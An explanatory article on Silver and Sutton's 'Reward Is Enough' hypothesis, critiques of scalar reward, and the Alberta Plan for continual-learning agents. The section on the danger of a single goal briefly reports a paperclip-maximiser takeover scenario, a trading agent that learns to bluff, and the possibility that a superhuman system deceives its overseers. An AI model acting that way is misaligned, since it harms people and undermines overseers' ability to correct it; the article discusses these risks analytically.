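# "Reward Is Enough" and "The Era of Experience": Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

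## What does "Reward Is Enough" claim?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can learn, by trial and error, which actions bring it the most reward over time. A reward is a signal, usually a single number, that measures progress towards a goal. *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposed that maximising reward can account for intelligence in general, in animals as well as in machines. All four were then at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Silver and Sutton have since extended the case, notably in the 2025 paper "Welcome to the Era of Experience".

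Silver, a lead author of the work on the game-playing program AlphaZero, left DeepMind by January 2026 and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that aims to reach superintelligence through RL (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for the foundations of RL (ACM, 2024). In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab with Khurram Javed (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026).

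"Reward Is Enough" (2021) argues at length that reward can explain intelligence, and conjectures more briefly that learning from reward could produce it. The separate criticism that large language models (neural networks first trained to predict human text) are the wrong place to start came later, mostly from Sutton.

### The reinforcement learning problem

An RL problem has two sides. The agent is the part that makes decisions. The environment is everything outside it, including the agent's own body, if it has one, and any people or animals nearby. At time t the agent receives an observation Oₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. The environment then produces the next observation, Oₜ₊₁, which can depend on chance as well as on what the agent did. Everything that has passed between them so far makes up the history:

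Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ

The agent's rule for choosing its next action, given this history, is its policy.

At every step the agent also receives a reward Rₜ. Its aim is to make the cumulative reward as large as possible, which can mean the plain sum over a fixed number of steps, the average per step, or a discounted sum:

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the eleventh step is worth about 0.35 now. Silver and colleagues add two constraints from real life. The agent has limited memory and computing power, and the environment keeps changing while the agent computes. For example, a lion keeps attacking while its prey decides whether to run.

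Reward alone is a poor guide to the next move, because a good action may lead to reward only much later. Most RL agents therefore learn a value function, V(s), which predicts how much reward is still to come from situation s. Sutton used chess to explain the difference between reward and value in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview about the paper. In chess, the reward is zero until the game ends, and the value function is the player's sense throughout the game of doing better or worse.

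An agent could learn its values by waiting for each game to finish and comparing its predictions with the result. Temporal difference learning is quicker off the mark: it compares each prediction with the next one. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already worked this way in 1959, as Sutton acknowledged in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), but there was no theory of why the method succeeded until Sutton proved that it converges in some important special cases. In its simplest form the update is

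V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent just left, s′ is the one it reached, and r is the reward it received in between. The quantity in brackets is the temporal difference error, the gap between the old prediction and a new one based on slightly more information. The step size α is a small fraction that sets how far the old prediction moves toward the new one.

Suppose a chess program's value function predicts its chance of winning. The program rates a position at 0.5, captures a piece, and rates the resulting position at 0.7. No reward has arrived, so r = 0. Let the discount factor γ be 1 and the step size α be 0.1. The error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the program raises the value of the earlier position to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52, learning from the move before the game ends. If it passes through the same two positions again and still rates the later one at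 0.7, the error is 0.18 and the earlier position's value becomes 0.538.

Temporal difference learning adjusts its estimates using later estimates, without waiting for the final result. Sutton used a board game to show why this can help. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain position loses nine times in ten. One day a new position leads to it, and the player happens to win anyway. A method that learns only from final results will rate the new position as winning, because the only game that included it was a win. Temporal difference learning will rate it as bad, because it led to a position that usually loses.

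### The hypothesis and its neighbours

Silver and colleagues' reward-is-enough hypothesis is that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ..." by an agent acting in its environment. On this view, an agent sees, remembers and talks because doing so helps it get reward.

Years earlier, Sutton had put forward a different claim with a similar name, the reward hypothesis. It states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, traces it to 2004 and sets out the conditions that goals must meet for it to hold. The reward hypothesis is about what reward can express, whereas the 2021 hypothesis is about the abilities an agent develops, without being asked to, when it pursues a single reward. In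 a footnote, Silver and colleagues warn against confusing the two, and *On Tasks and Rewards*, a set of slides from Precup's teaching, also presents them as separate.

Neither claim implies the other. Every goal might be expressible as a reward, even if pursuing those rewards never led to language. And some human goals might be impossible to express as a single number, even if hunger explained most of what a squirrel can do. Critics such as Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute the use of a single number.

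Silver and colleagues claim that abilities will appear even when the reward does not specify them. This is much stronger than the trivial claim that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance by giving a point for each grammatical sentence.

The argument so far does not depend on how the agent works or whether anyone could build it. Later, "Reward Is Enough" conjectures that powerful agents which learn by trial and error in a complex enough environment will in practice develop general intelligence. When an interviewer complained that the paper offered too little on how an agent models the world, Sutton fell back on the narrower claim: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." His co-authors would presumably agree, but the abstract also suggests that RL agents "could constitute a solution to artificial general intelligence",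 and much of the attention the paper drew was for that suggestion.

Sutton, following the computer scientist John McCarthy, defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Part of the hypothesis follows from this definition, and he told AIhub that an agent with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". Whether such an agent would also see, remember, talk and bargain depends on the world it lives in, and most of the paper argues that some worlds would lead an agent to develop these abilities.

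### From rich environments to abilities

AI researchers have usually given each ability its own objective, such as recognising objects for perception, parsing sentences for language, or finding the equilibrium of a game for social intelligence. Silver and colleagues argue that, in a complex enough environment, the single objective of maximising reward would contain all these specialised ones. If an agent needs a whole range of abilities to do well in an environment, then the behaviour that collects the most reward there must display those abilities, because behaviour that lacked them would collect less.

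"Reward Is Enough" illustrates its claim mainly with a squirrel whose reward is having eaten enough. To keep hunger down, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places later. It also needs some social intelligence, because other squirrels steal and bluffing about where the nuts are can help. This complexity comes from the squirrel's muscles and joints, the leaves and soil that the nuts lie in, the weather, ageing and injury, and very little of it is in the reward. The paper also argues that reward helps explain why an ability exists at all. An animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten, while a classifier trained to do the same does so only because somebody set it that task.

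"Reward Is Enough" suggests that the emergence of intelligence may not depend much on the choice of reward, so nobody has to find a specially designed one. Hunger might be an especially good reward because evolution tuned it, so the paper also considers an arbitrary reward, in which an agent gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To do this really well, the agent might have to learn about tides and where they leave pebbles, use tools and vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a corporation that collects pebbles.

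The pebble example is important to the argument, and it depends heavily on the word "maximise". An agent that walks up and down one beach forever also gets a steady reward. It will build a corporation only if it can progress from one approach to the other, through long stretches in which the new approach may earn less reward than the old one. "Reward Is Enough" defines a good agent as one that succeeds in maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". Given such an agent, the argument is fairly convincing, but it gives no reason to expect that any particular learning method will produce one.

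"Reward Is Enough" also accepts that some knowledge may have to be inborn. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. The paper attributes such knowledge to evolution in animals and to design in machines, but argues that there is a limit to how much can be inborn. A person might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might face locusts, war or blindness. Preparing for all these possible lives would take far more knowledge than one brain can hold, so an agent has to learn most of what it needs from the life it actually leads.

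### Two hard cases: language and imitation

Language is a hard case for the hypothesis because recent advances came from a different objective, predicting the next word in a large body of text. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that success in 2021, but argued that this objective may not be enough. People use language while doing other things, such as carrying an awkward object together. They also use it to get results, as when a salesperson learns which phrases sell. And they need it for events that no existing text covers, like a new disease or a rival's new grievance, where they have to work out what to say by trial and error.

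"Reward Is Enough" treats an utterance as an action like any other, which affects the speaker's reward by changing what other agents do. An agent that understands "danger" avoids harm, and one that can say "fetch" to a dog gets the object brought to it. In more complex cases, an agent may eat only if it can negotiate for food or follow a long description of where to find it.

This explains reasonably well why using language brings reward in a world already full of speakers, but how a child acquires language is harder to explain this way. The psychologist Stephen Hanson, who interviewed Sutton for AIhub, raised an old objection to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. When a mother corrects "we go to the store" to "we went to the store", the child repeats the mistake, and it is hard to identify the reward. Sutton replied that RL researchers, unlike behaviourists, study what goes on inside the mind,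 which is true but does not identify the child's reward.

Imitation is a difficult case because copying looks like an alternative to trial and error. In AI, imitation commonly means behavioural cloning, in which a program learns to reproduce a teacher's recorded actions. Cloning assumes that the learner can see exactly what the teacher did and faces the same problem as the teacher. A baby watching its mother has neither advantage. It has no data set, it must work out how her hand corresponds to its own, and it does better to copy her choice of food than her muscle movements. It will also see some people do things it should avoid. Imitation may not even require another agent, since a person can get the idea for a bridge from a log that has fallen across a stream.

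Silver and colleagues treat other agents as part of the environment and suggest that a reward maximiser will watch them because doing so is useful. They offer this as speculation and give no experiment to support it. They were quite favourable to imitation as a fast way to gain knowledge, but Sutton has since been much more critical of it.

### AlphaZero, the main evidence

For a working example the paper relies mostly on AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave this program the rules of a game and no other knowledge of how to play it. A neural network takes in the board position and puts out two things: a probability for each possible move, p, and a value, v, which predicts the result. Before each move the program runs a tree search, playing out many possible continuations and using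 p and v to decide which ones deserve attention. The search yields an improved set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides, and when the game ends it receives a score z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference between z and v moves the predicted value towards the actual result. The term in π and p moves the network's initial move probabilities towards those produced by the search, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The improved network then plays the next games, and the process repeats. AlphaZero's games end, so its value network can learn from final results without the step-by-step update described above.

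The team trained a separate copy for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from random play and using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. In chess the program overtook Stockfish, a world-champion engine, after four hours. The fully trained versions then played matches of 100 games:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
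| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three days' training) | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero discovered each of the twelve most popular human chess openings on its own. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

In 2021, Silver and colleagues pointed to the variety of skills that a single reward had produced. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems with separate methods, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned all of them together. In chess it learned about king safety and piece mobility, though neither was part of its reward. These results are real evidence, and the paper's best, that abilities can arise without being rewarded directly.

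But a board game leaves out most of what makes the squirrel's life hard. The program can see the whole position, and the reward is unambiguous. It has the exact rules, so it can look ahead without ever being wrong about what a move will do. It can play as many games as its chips allow, at no risk, against an opponent that is always as good as itself. The learning method was general, but the skills it produced did not transfer between games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, describes AlphaZero's generality as limited to three games and notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. And because winning at Go doesn't require language, the program could not have shown that reward produces language.

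"Reward Is Enough" also cites agents that learned Atari video games and robot grasping, but concedes that all its examples are "far narrower in scope" than the environments animals face. In slides on the paper for a 2025 McGill University course, also titled *Reward is Enough*, the lecturer calls the argument a thought experiment and says that most environments in RL research are definitely not rich enough to test it, but that the natural world would be. The lecturer also suggests "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title.

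### Why not prediction or human data?

"Reward Is Enough" also considers whether something other than reward could be enough. A system that only predicts its observations, or finds patterns in them, may come to understand its world very well, but it has no way to choose actions. This kind of learning therefore "cannot in isolation be enough for goal-oriented intelligence". Supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled or acted out, does produce behaviour, but only human behaviour. A general intelligence might have to pursue goals that no human has had, in places unfamiliar to humans. Even where human data is plentiful, Silver and colleagues expect a program that imitates it to miss solutions that nobody has thought of.

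They make a similar case against offline learning, which uses a fixed store of recorded experience. A large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut-harvesting machine. An agent that is still acting can try things, discover where its knowledge is wrong and correct the mistakes that matter most at the moment. They also count reproductive success as a reward, which makes evolution an instance of their own explanation instead of a rival to it.

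These are good arguments against prediction or imitation alone. They are much weaker against a mixture, in which a system learns first from human data and then from reward. "Reward Is Enough" does not rule out such a mixture. The authors expect a good agent to use extra signals, such as predictions of its observations and the example of others, to learn faster.

"Reward Is Enough" offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. It says that the speed of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into the algorithm, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. It also says that an agent with a very long life cannot learn at all without feedback along the way. AlphaZero, which receives one reward at the end of each game, is therefore a less natural model for the squirrel than it first appears. A value function helps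 fill the gaps between rewards, but it too has to learn from rewards the agent receives.

"Reward Is Enough" names a few ways to build the agent, such as improving the policy directly or learning values and a model of the world and then planning with them, and leaves the choice to other researchers. This is reasonable in a paper about the problem rather than the solution, but it makes the conjecture hard to refute. When an RL agent falls short, a defender can always reply that the algorithm was too weak or the environment too simple.

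## Can a single number express everything an agent should want?

The squirrel, the pebble collector and AlphaZero all learn from a reward that is a single number. Vamplew and colleagues do not dispute that maximising reward can produce intelligent behaviour, but they object to using a single number. They argue that an agent in the real world usually has several conflicting objectives, so its reward should be a vector, with a separate number for each objective. A self-driving car, for example, should keep the journey short, save energy and avoid harm to people, animals and property.

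"Reward Is Enough" addresses this question briefly. Silver and colleagues note that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and they treat learning with several objectives as a special case of the general problem. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Sutton put it more bluntly after a talk they gave in 2015, saying "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

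### What a weighted sum misses

Suppose an animal has three plans for the day, each of which yields some food and some water. Plan A yields 10 units of food and no water, or (10, 0). Plan B yields (0, 10), and plan C yields (4, 4). A weighted sum gives food a weight w between 0 and 1 and gives water the remaining 1 − w, so the plans score

A: 10w  B: 10(1 − w)  C: 4

At least one of the two weights is always a half or more. Either A or B therefore scores at least 5, and no choice of weights selects C. But an animal that needs both food and water should judge a plan by whichever of the two it provides less of. By that standard C is worth 4 and the other two are worth nothing. Plans like C lie in a dent in the curve of best available trade-offs, and Vamplew and colleagues point out that no weighted sum will select them.

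The example counts against weighted sums but not against scalar reward in general, because the reward can be defined differently. Suppose it is zero all day and then, at the end, equals the smaller of the two totals. The three plans then score 0, 0 and 4, so an agent that maximises this single number picks C.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley anticipate this reply and point out its drawbacks. One is that the agent has to remember its totals of food and water and treat them as part of its situation. Suppose it has an hour left, in which it can find either 2 more units of food or 2 more of water. If it has (5, 1) so far, it should look for water, and if it has (1, 5), it should look for food, even if its surroundings are identical. Another drawback is that the reward arrives only once, which makes learning slow. A designer can speed it up by making the reward after each step equal to the change in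 the smaller total. Moving from (3, 1) to (3, 2) would then give a reward of 1, and the day's rewards would still add up to the right amount. But finding more food while short of water would give no reward, even if the food turned out to matter later.

### One run, or the average of many

The reply works less well when what counts is the average over many runs. A utility function is a rule, such as "take the smaller total", that turns several totals into one number. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between applying this function to each run and then averaging the results, and averaging the totals across runs before applying it. A patient who will undergo a treatment once cares about the first, while a company that processes large numbers of video-editing jobs every day cares about the second, because only the average power use and speed affect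 it.

If the agent tosses a coin each day to choose between A and B, its smaller total is 0 every day, but its daily average is (5, 5), which is better than C. An animal that did this would die of thirst, whereas a depot that stored both goods would end up better supplied than with C. No scalar reward given each day can make the coin toss better than both A and B, because the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the rewards for A and B.

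A defender of scalar reward could treat all the days as one long run and reward the agent according to its totals over the whole period. This fits Silver and colleagues' picture of an agent with one long life, though the agent must track its totals for much longer. The approach is harder to apply when the runs belong to many separate agents.

Some goals involve several timescales. Mertens and colleagues, who include Vamplew, give the example of three workers who share three toxic tasks. The most skilled worker takes a daily dose of about 17.5 from the most toxic task, and the next most skilled would take 28. The harm from one day's dose rises most steeply around 25, so for daily safety the most skilled worker should always do that task. But after thirty days this worker has taken about 525, which is past the point, around 400, where the harm from a month's total rises most steeply. A scalar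 reward could add these two harms if the agent tracked each worker's dose. The full example also counts harm from average exposure over many months, which raises the problem of averages again.

### When priorities change

Vector reward still lets an agent adapt faster than the end-of-day payment does when priorities change. An agent that has tried all three plans and received 0, 0 and 4 cannot tell A from B. If water stops mattering, A becomes the best plan, but the agent has to discover this by trial and error. An agent that recorded (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) can switch at once. It can also prepare policies in advance for many possible priorities. This matters because people's priorities change, and designers rarely get them right the first time.

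The advantage shrinks if the scalar agent already observes both totals, as the reply requires. Such an agent could learn to predict food and water separately, and "Reward Is Enough" doesn't rule this out. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede that a scalar agent with a world model (a learned prediction of what its actions will do) would keep some of its knowledge when the reward changed, and that vector methods generally need more computation. Their own agents also eventually combine the numbers with a utility function. The practical dispute is therefore mostly about whether the designer combines the objectives before the agent sees them or the agent combines them afterwards. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues proposed a framework that covers both cases in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

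The same choice arises in training AI systems from human feedback. *LEMUR* (2026) criticises the standard method because it compresses people's comparisons into one score, which can mix up distinct criteria. The paper proposes learning a separate reward from each kind of feedback.

Vamplew and colleagues concede that scalar reward can account for knowledge, learning and imitation, and that it can give rise to language. They doubt that it can explain the subtler uses of language, such as persuading someone while keeping their trust. This doubt seems weak, because a scalar agent that lost someone's trust would also get less reward later.

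### The conditions for a scalar reward

Bowling and colleagues approach the question from the other end. They start with preferences and ask when a reward exists that matches them. A goal, in their treatment, is a ranking of possible histories and of gambles between histories. They state five axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
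- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same experience t to the start of two futures multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

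The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility u for every complete history, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This already yields a scalar reward of a kind, since one can pay the agent the change in utility after each step. But that reward may depend on everything that has ever happened. The fifth axiom removes the dependence. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

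u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h is the history that begins with the experience t and continues with h. The reward now depends only on the latest step, and its discounted sum over time reproduces the agent's preferences.

The goal of maximising the smaller of two totals, food and water, in each run satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth. To an animal that starts with nothing, finding 5 units of food and finding 5 units of water are equally useless. Once it has 5 units of water, finding the food is much better. The gap in value between the two futures was zero at the start, and multiplying zero by any factor γ still gives zero. Including the running totals in what the agent observes fixes the violation.

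Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case from a 2021 paper by David Abel and others, including Precup and Singh, who also co-wrote "Reward Is Enough". Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, each with a left and a right door, and the goal is to choose different doors in the two rooms. If a reward makes both left-right and right-left optimal, then the two doors in each room must be equally good, so left-left is optimal too. To solve this, the agent again has to remember which door it took first.

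Memory of a single run does not help with the other goals, because they depend on the average of many runs. Such goals violate independence. Plans A and B are equally bad, so independence implies that a coin toss between them is no better than either, but the coin toss is better when judged by the average of many runs.

### Strict priorities

A lexicographic goal, like the order of words in a dictionary, puts one objective first and uses the next only to break ties. Such a goal violates the continuity axiom, and Vamplew and colleagues cite it as a kind of goal that no single number can represent.

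Suppose a delivery robot must above all avoid injuring anyone, and should otherwise be quick. It ranks a quick, safe delivery above a slow, safe one, and both above an injury. Continuity requires that at some risk of injury, a quick delivery is as good as a slow, safe one. A strict priority violates this, because even a one-in-a-trillion risk is too much. But a scalar reward always implies such a risk. If an injury subtracts a million points and speed adds ten, the robot will accept a risk of up to about one in 100,000.

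*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out what replaces scalar reward in such cases. It builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, which shows that preferences without continuity still have a utility, but one made of several numbers that the agent compares in order. If a single outcome counts as infinitely bad, two numbers are enough. The first tracks the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second tracks the expected reward if it is avoided. As with scalar reward, the best policy can be a fixed rule with no randomness.

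This is a real counterexample to the reward hypothesis, but it may not matter much in practice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives people would never trade off may be uncommon, and that a scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. Almost every action also changes the risk of injury slightly, so a robot that gave strict priority to avoiding injury would hardly ever get to consider its second objective, and might never leave the depot. For most purposes, a very large penalty for injury is probably closer to what people want.

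Shortcuts for combining criteria into one number can get the priorities wrong, though. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, uses a scalar reward meant to put five primary criteria ahead of four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, the reward counts only the primary criteria it meets; otherwise it counts every criterion met. So an idea that meets all five primary criteria earns 5, while one that meets only three primary criteria but all four secondary ones earns 7. Giving five points for each primary criterion and one for each secondary criterion would have kept the intended order.

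### Do animals have a single reward?

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution may optimise for one thing, reproductive success, but the animals it produces have many drives, including hunger, thirst, pain and the need for company. These drives work on different timescales, since pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. No known signal in the brain could serve as a global reward. The best-known candidate, dopamine, seems to carry the difference between expected and actual reward, much like the temporal difference error. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex seems to put different goods on a common scale, but it values food more when the animal is hungry.

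Hamidi and Deacon (2025) also criticize the reward hypothesis in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, but they grant that having several drives does not refute it. A formula can combine the drives into one number, and hunger can be part of the animal's situation, like the running totals above. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha reports a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas that also distinguished reward from pleasure and pain. For example, an athlete may accept pain in training for a later goal.

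Hamidi and Deacon see a more serious problem in limits that an animal must not cross. Suppose a forager should gather as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of death at or below 1%. A meadow yields 10 units at a 2% risk, a hedge yields 3 at 1%, and the burrow yields nothing at no risk. The meadow breaks the limit, so the hedge is better. But if the forager spends half its days in the burrow, the meadow yields an average of 5 units at 1%, and the hedge 1.5 at 0.5%. Both are then within the limit, so the meadow is better. Independence rules out this reversal. Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same form and show that such goals can also break continuity.

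It is not clear that any animal has such a goal. A limit on average risk is different from a lethal limit on hunger, and a reward for staying alive would already teach an animal not to starve. The biological evidence shows that brains use several signals, but not whether one number could summarise the resulting preferences.

### The danger of a single goal

Vamplew and colleagues would advise against using scalar reward even if it were enough to produce general intelligence. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources. A milder case is software that trades a household's solar power and learns to bluff other traders because bluffing saves money. "Reward Is Enough" does not discuss such risks.

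As an alternative, they propose a cycle of review and adjustment. The system first learns a set of policies that covers every way of weighing its objectives, then follows the one that fits its current priorities. An overseer reviews the results, after an incident or at regular intervals, and can change the priorities, retrain the system or add a missing objective. Because the objectives remain separate, the system can explain a decision by its trade-offs, for instance that a route took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of a collision. When the system is too unsure, it should defer to a person or shut down safely. Their example of such a case is a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. Silver and Sutton's 2025 proposal for a reward function that users can correct has a similar aim.

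Vamplew and colleagues admit that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers, or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. There is a further limit. Separate objectives make a system easier to inspect, but much of the danger in the paperclip story comes from what the designers left out, and a vector can omit human welfare as easily as a single number can. Nor does discouraging excess require a vector. Vamplew and colleagues suggested in 2024 a utility for single-objective agents that peaks at a target ω:

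u = −|ω − total reward|

If the target is 100 pebbles, the agent scores 0 for collecting 100 and −50 for collecting 150. It would have no reason to collect more than 100, although it might still go to great lengths to make sure it had exactly that many.

### Is the hypothesis too vague to test?

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the reward-is-enough hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". As he reads it, the argument defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then uses reward maximisation to explain intelligence. He likens this to the character in Molière who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing property. He also warns against assuming that every ability exists because it earned a reward. An ability may be a by-product, like the decorated spaces between the arches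 of St Mark's in Venice, which are there only because the architect chose arches.

The charge of circularity is fair against the definition, but less fair against the prediction that abilities will appear without being rewarded directly, because that prediction could turn out to be false. A researcher could test it by fixing an environment, a simple reward and an amount of training in advance, and checking whether, say, language emerges. Until someone fixes these conditions, a defender can still blame any failure on the algorithm or the environment.

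Roitblat also objects that reward can only select among behaviours that something else has supplied. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. The objection holds for AlphaZero's legal moves, but not for the strategies it built from them. His stronger point is that a general intelligence would have to form its own representations of a problem, which AlphaZero did not do.

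### Is reward too thin a signal?

A related worry is that one number per step, which is often zero, gives an agent too little to learn from. Silver and colleagues reply that the agent can make richer signals for itself. Its value function lets it learn between rewards, and it can train a world model on every observation, including those without a reward.

The agent may also have internal rewards. Silver and colleagues say in a footnote that these can differ from the main goal as long as the designer chooses them to serve it. Vamplew and colleagues give an example from nature: taste rewards an animal at once for eating nutrients whose benefits arrive much later. Curiosity, a reward for finding or learning something new, could work in the same way. In a 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton showed a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next to illustrate an agent that sets its own sub-problems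 in pursuit of reward (The Tech, 2026). A baby gets no food from playing with a piece of string, but what it learns may be useful later. An ideal maximiser would not need a separate reward for exploring, because it could work out how much was worthwhile. Real agents can't do this calculation, so a built-in reward for novelty is a useful shortcut.

Hamidi and Deacon see the search for novelty as more independent of reward. In their account, evolution combines the pursuit of fitness with an open-ended search that has no objective, and that search produces new ways of life and even new goals. A search guided only by reward can miss these, since the first steps toward them may bring no reward.

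Whether curiosity is a means to reward or a rival to it depends on what happens when the two conflict. Curiosity is a means if it evolved or was designed in because it raises the main reward over a lifetime, and if the agent explores less once exploring stops raising that reward. If the agent keeps exploring at the main reward's expense, curiosity has become a second goal. For example, an agent rewarded for every surprise might spend its life watching static on a television. Silver and colleagues' explanation of intelligence can accommodate the first case by treating reproductive success as the main reward and curiosity as a means to it. But when people build an agent, either the designer or the agent has to find internal rewards that serve the main one. Vamplew and colleagues argue that it is more practical to design such rewards directly than to expect an agent to invent them. If they are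 right, the designer has to supply more than a main reward such as a point per pebble.

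## How would an agent that learns from experience work, and could people steer it?

If a designer cannot list every internal reward an agent will need, the agent needs a way to set itself smaller goals. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) proposes one. It sets out a research programme for the following five to ten years, aimed at building an agent that starts with a simple design and becomes complex only because it spends a long time in a complex world.

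### An agent that never stops learning

The Alberta agent has four parts. Perception combines the latest observation with earlier ones into a state, which summarizes the agent's experience so far. The policy and the value function both work from that state. The transition model, which is the agent's world model, predicts the next state and reward. To plan, the agent uses the transition model to imagine the results of actions, judges those results with the value function, and adjusts its policy.

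The agent's perception, policy and value function have to run at every time step so that it can always react. Planning runs in the background and may take many steps to finish. Until it does, the policy can choose an action that delays the decision without committing the agent to anything.

Every part of the agent also learns at every time step, so there is no training phase after which learning stops. Sutton and colleagues call this requirement temporal uniformity. They allow that exceptions may sometimes make sense, but they try to keep to the rule. They also give low priority to human-labelled data and built-in expertise, because these usually don't scale with computing power.

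The plan has twelve steps. The first two concern features, quantities that the agent computes from its input, such as whether a nut is nearby. In step 1 the features are fixed and the agent learns how much weight to give each one. After each prediction it updates the weight of feature i:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ(y* − y)xᵢ

Here y is the prediction, y* the correct answer, and xᵢ the feature's value, rescaled to a standard range. Conventional methods often use a single step size α, which an expert sets by hand. Sutton and colleagues want the agent to learn a separate αᵢ for each feature, so that it learns quickly from relevant features and slowly from irrelevant ones. In step 2 the agent also invents new features and discards the least promising.

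Steps 3 to 6 extend these methods to predictions over time and to choosing actions, including in tasks that never end. Steps 7 to 9 add planning and a first complete prototype, which can look ahead only one action at a time. Steps 10 and 11 give the agent skills, and in step 12 the agent helps a person or another agent make decisions.

### How the agent builds its own skills

Planning a day one muscle movement at a time would take a squirrel too long, so it needs larger units, such as "go to the oak tree". RL researchers call such a unit an option, which consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop following it. Step 10 describes how an agent could find useful options by itself, in a sequence called STOMP (SubTask, Option, Model, Planning).

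The agent first turns each of its highest-ranked features into a subtask. If the feature is "at the oak tree", the subtask is to end up there. The agent gets a bonus for doing so, and all the ordinary rewards on the way still count. Suppose the bonus is 10, and the penalty for danger is 5 on a short route across open ground and 2 on a longer route through the bushes. The routes score 5 and 8, so the agent learns the longer one. If the subtask ignored ordinary rewards, the agent would learn to run across the open ground.

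Learning to solve the subtask gives the agent an option. The agent then learns a model of the option, which predicts where the agent will be when the option ends and how much reward it will collect on the way. With several such models, the agent can plan a day in a few large steps.

Step 11, the Oak architecture, gives the agent continual feedback on whether each feature, subtask, option and model is useful. If a model never helps with planning, the agent eventually deletes it along with its option and subtask, and tries a new feature. The agent can also combine options, as a pianist combines keys in a chord.

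This answers the problem of internal rewards more specifically than "Reward Is Enough" did, but it moves much of the difficulty to the features. An agent that has no feature for "at the oak tree" can't make a subtask of getting there. Sutton and colleagues describe perception as perhaps the least well understood part of their agent. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the STOMP steps in small experiments with simple settings, such as a grid of four rooms. They ran the steps one after another and left running them all at once for later work.

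### Why not train once and stop?

The main argument for continual learning is the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton set out in 2024. It holds that the world is far larger and more complex than any agent in it, so an agent does better to use its limited capacity for its current situation and to adapt as that situation changes. "Reward Is Enough" makes a similar case against relying on inborn knowledge. "The World Is Bigger!" (2025) argues that the hypothesis holds for an agent of any capacity, because the agent is itself embedded in the environment.

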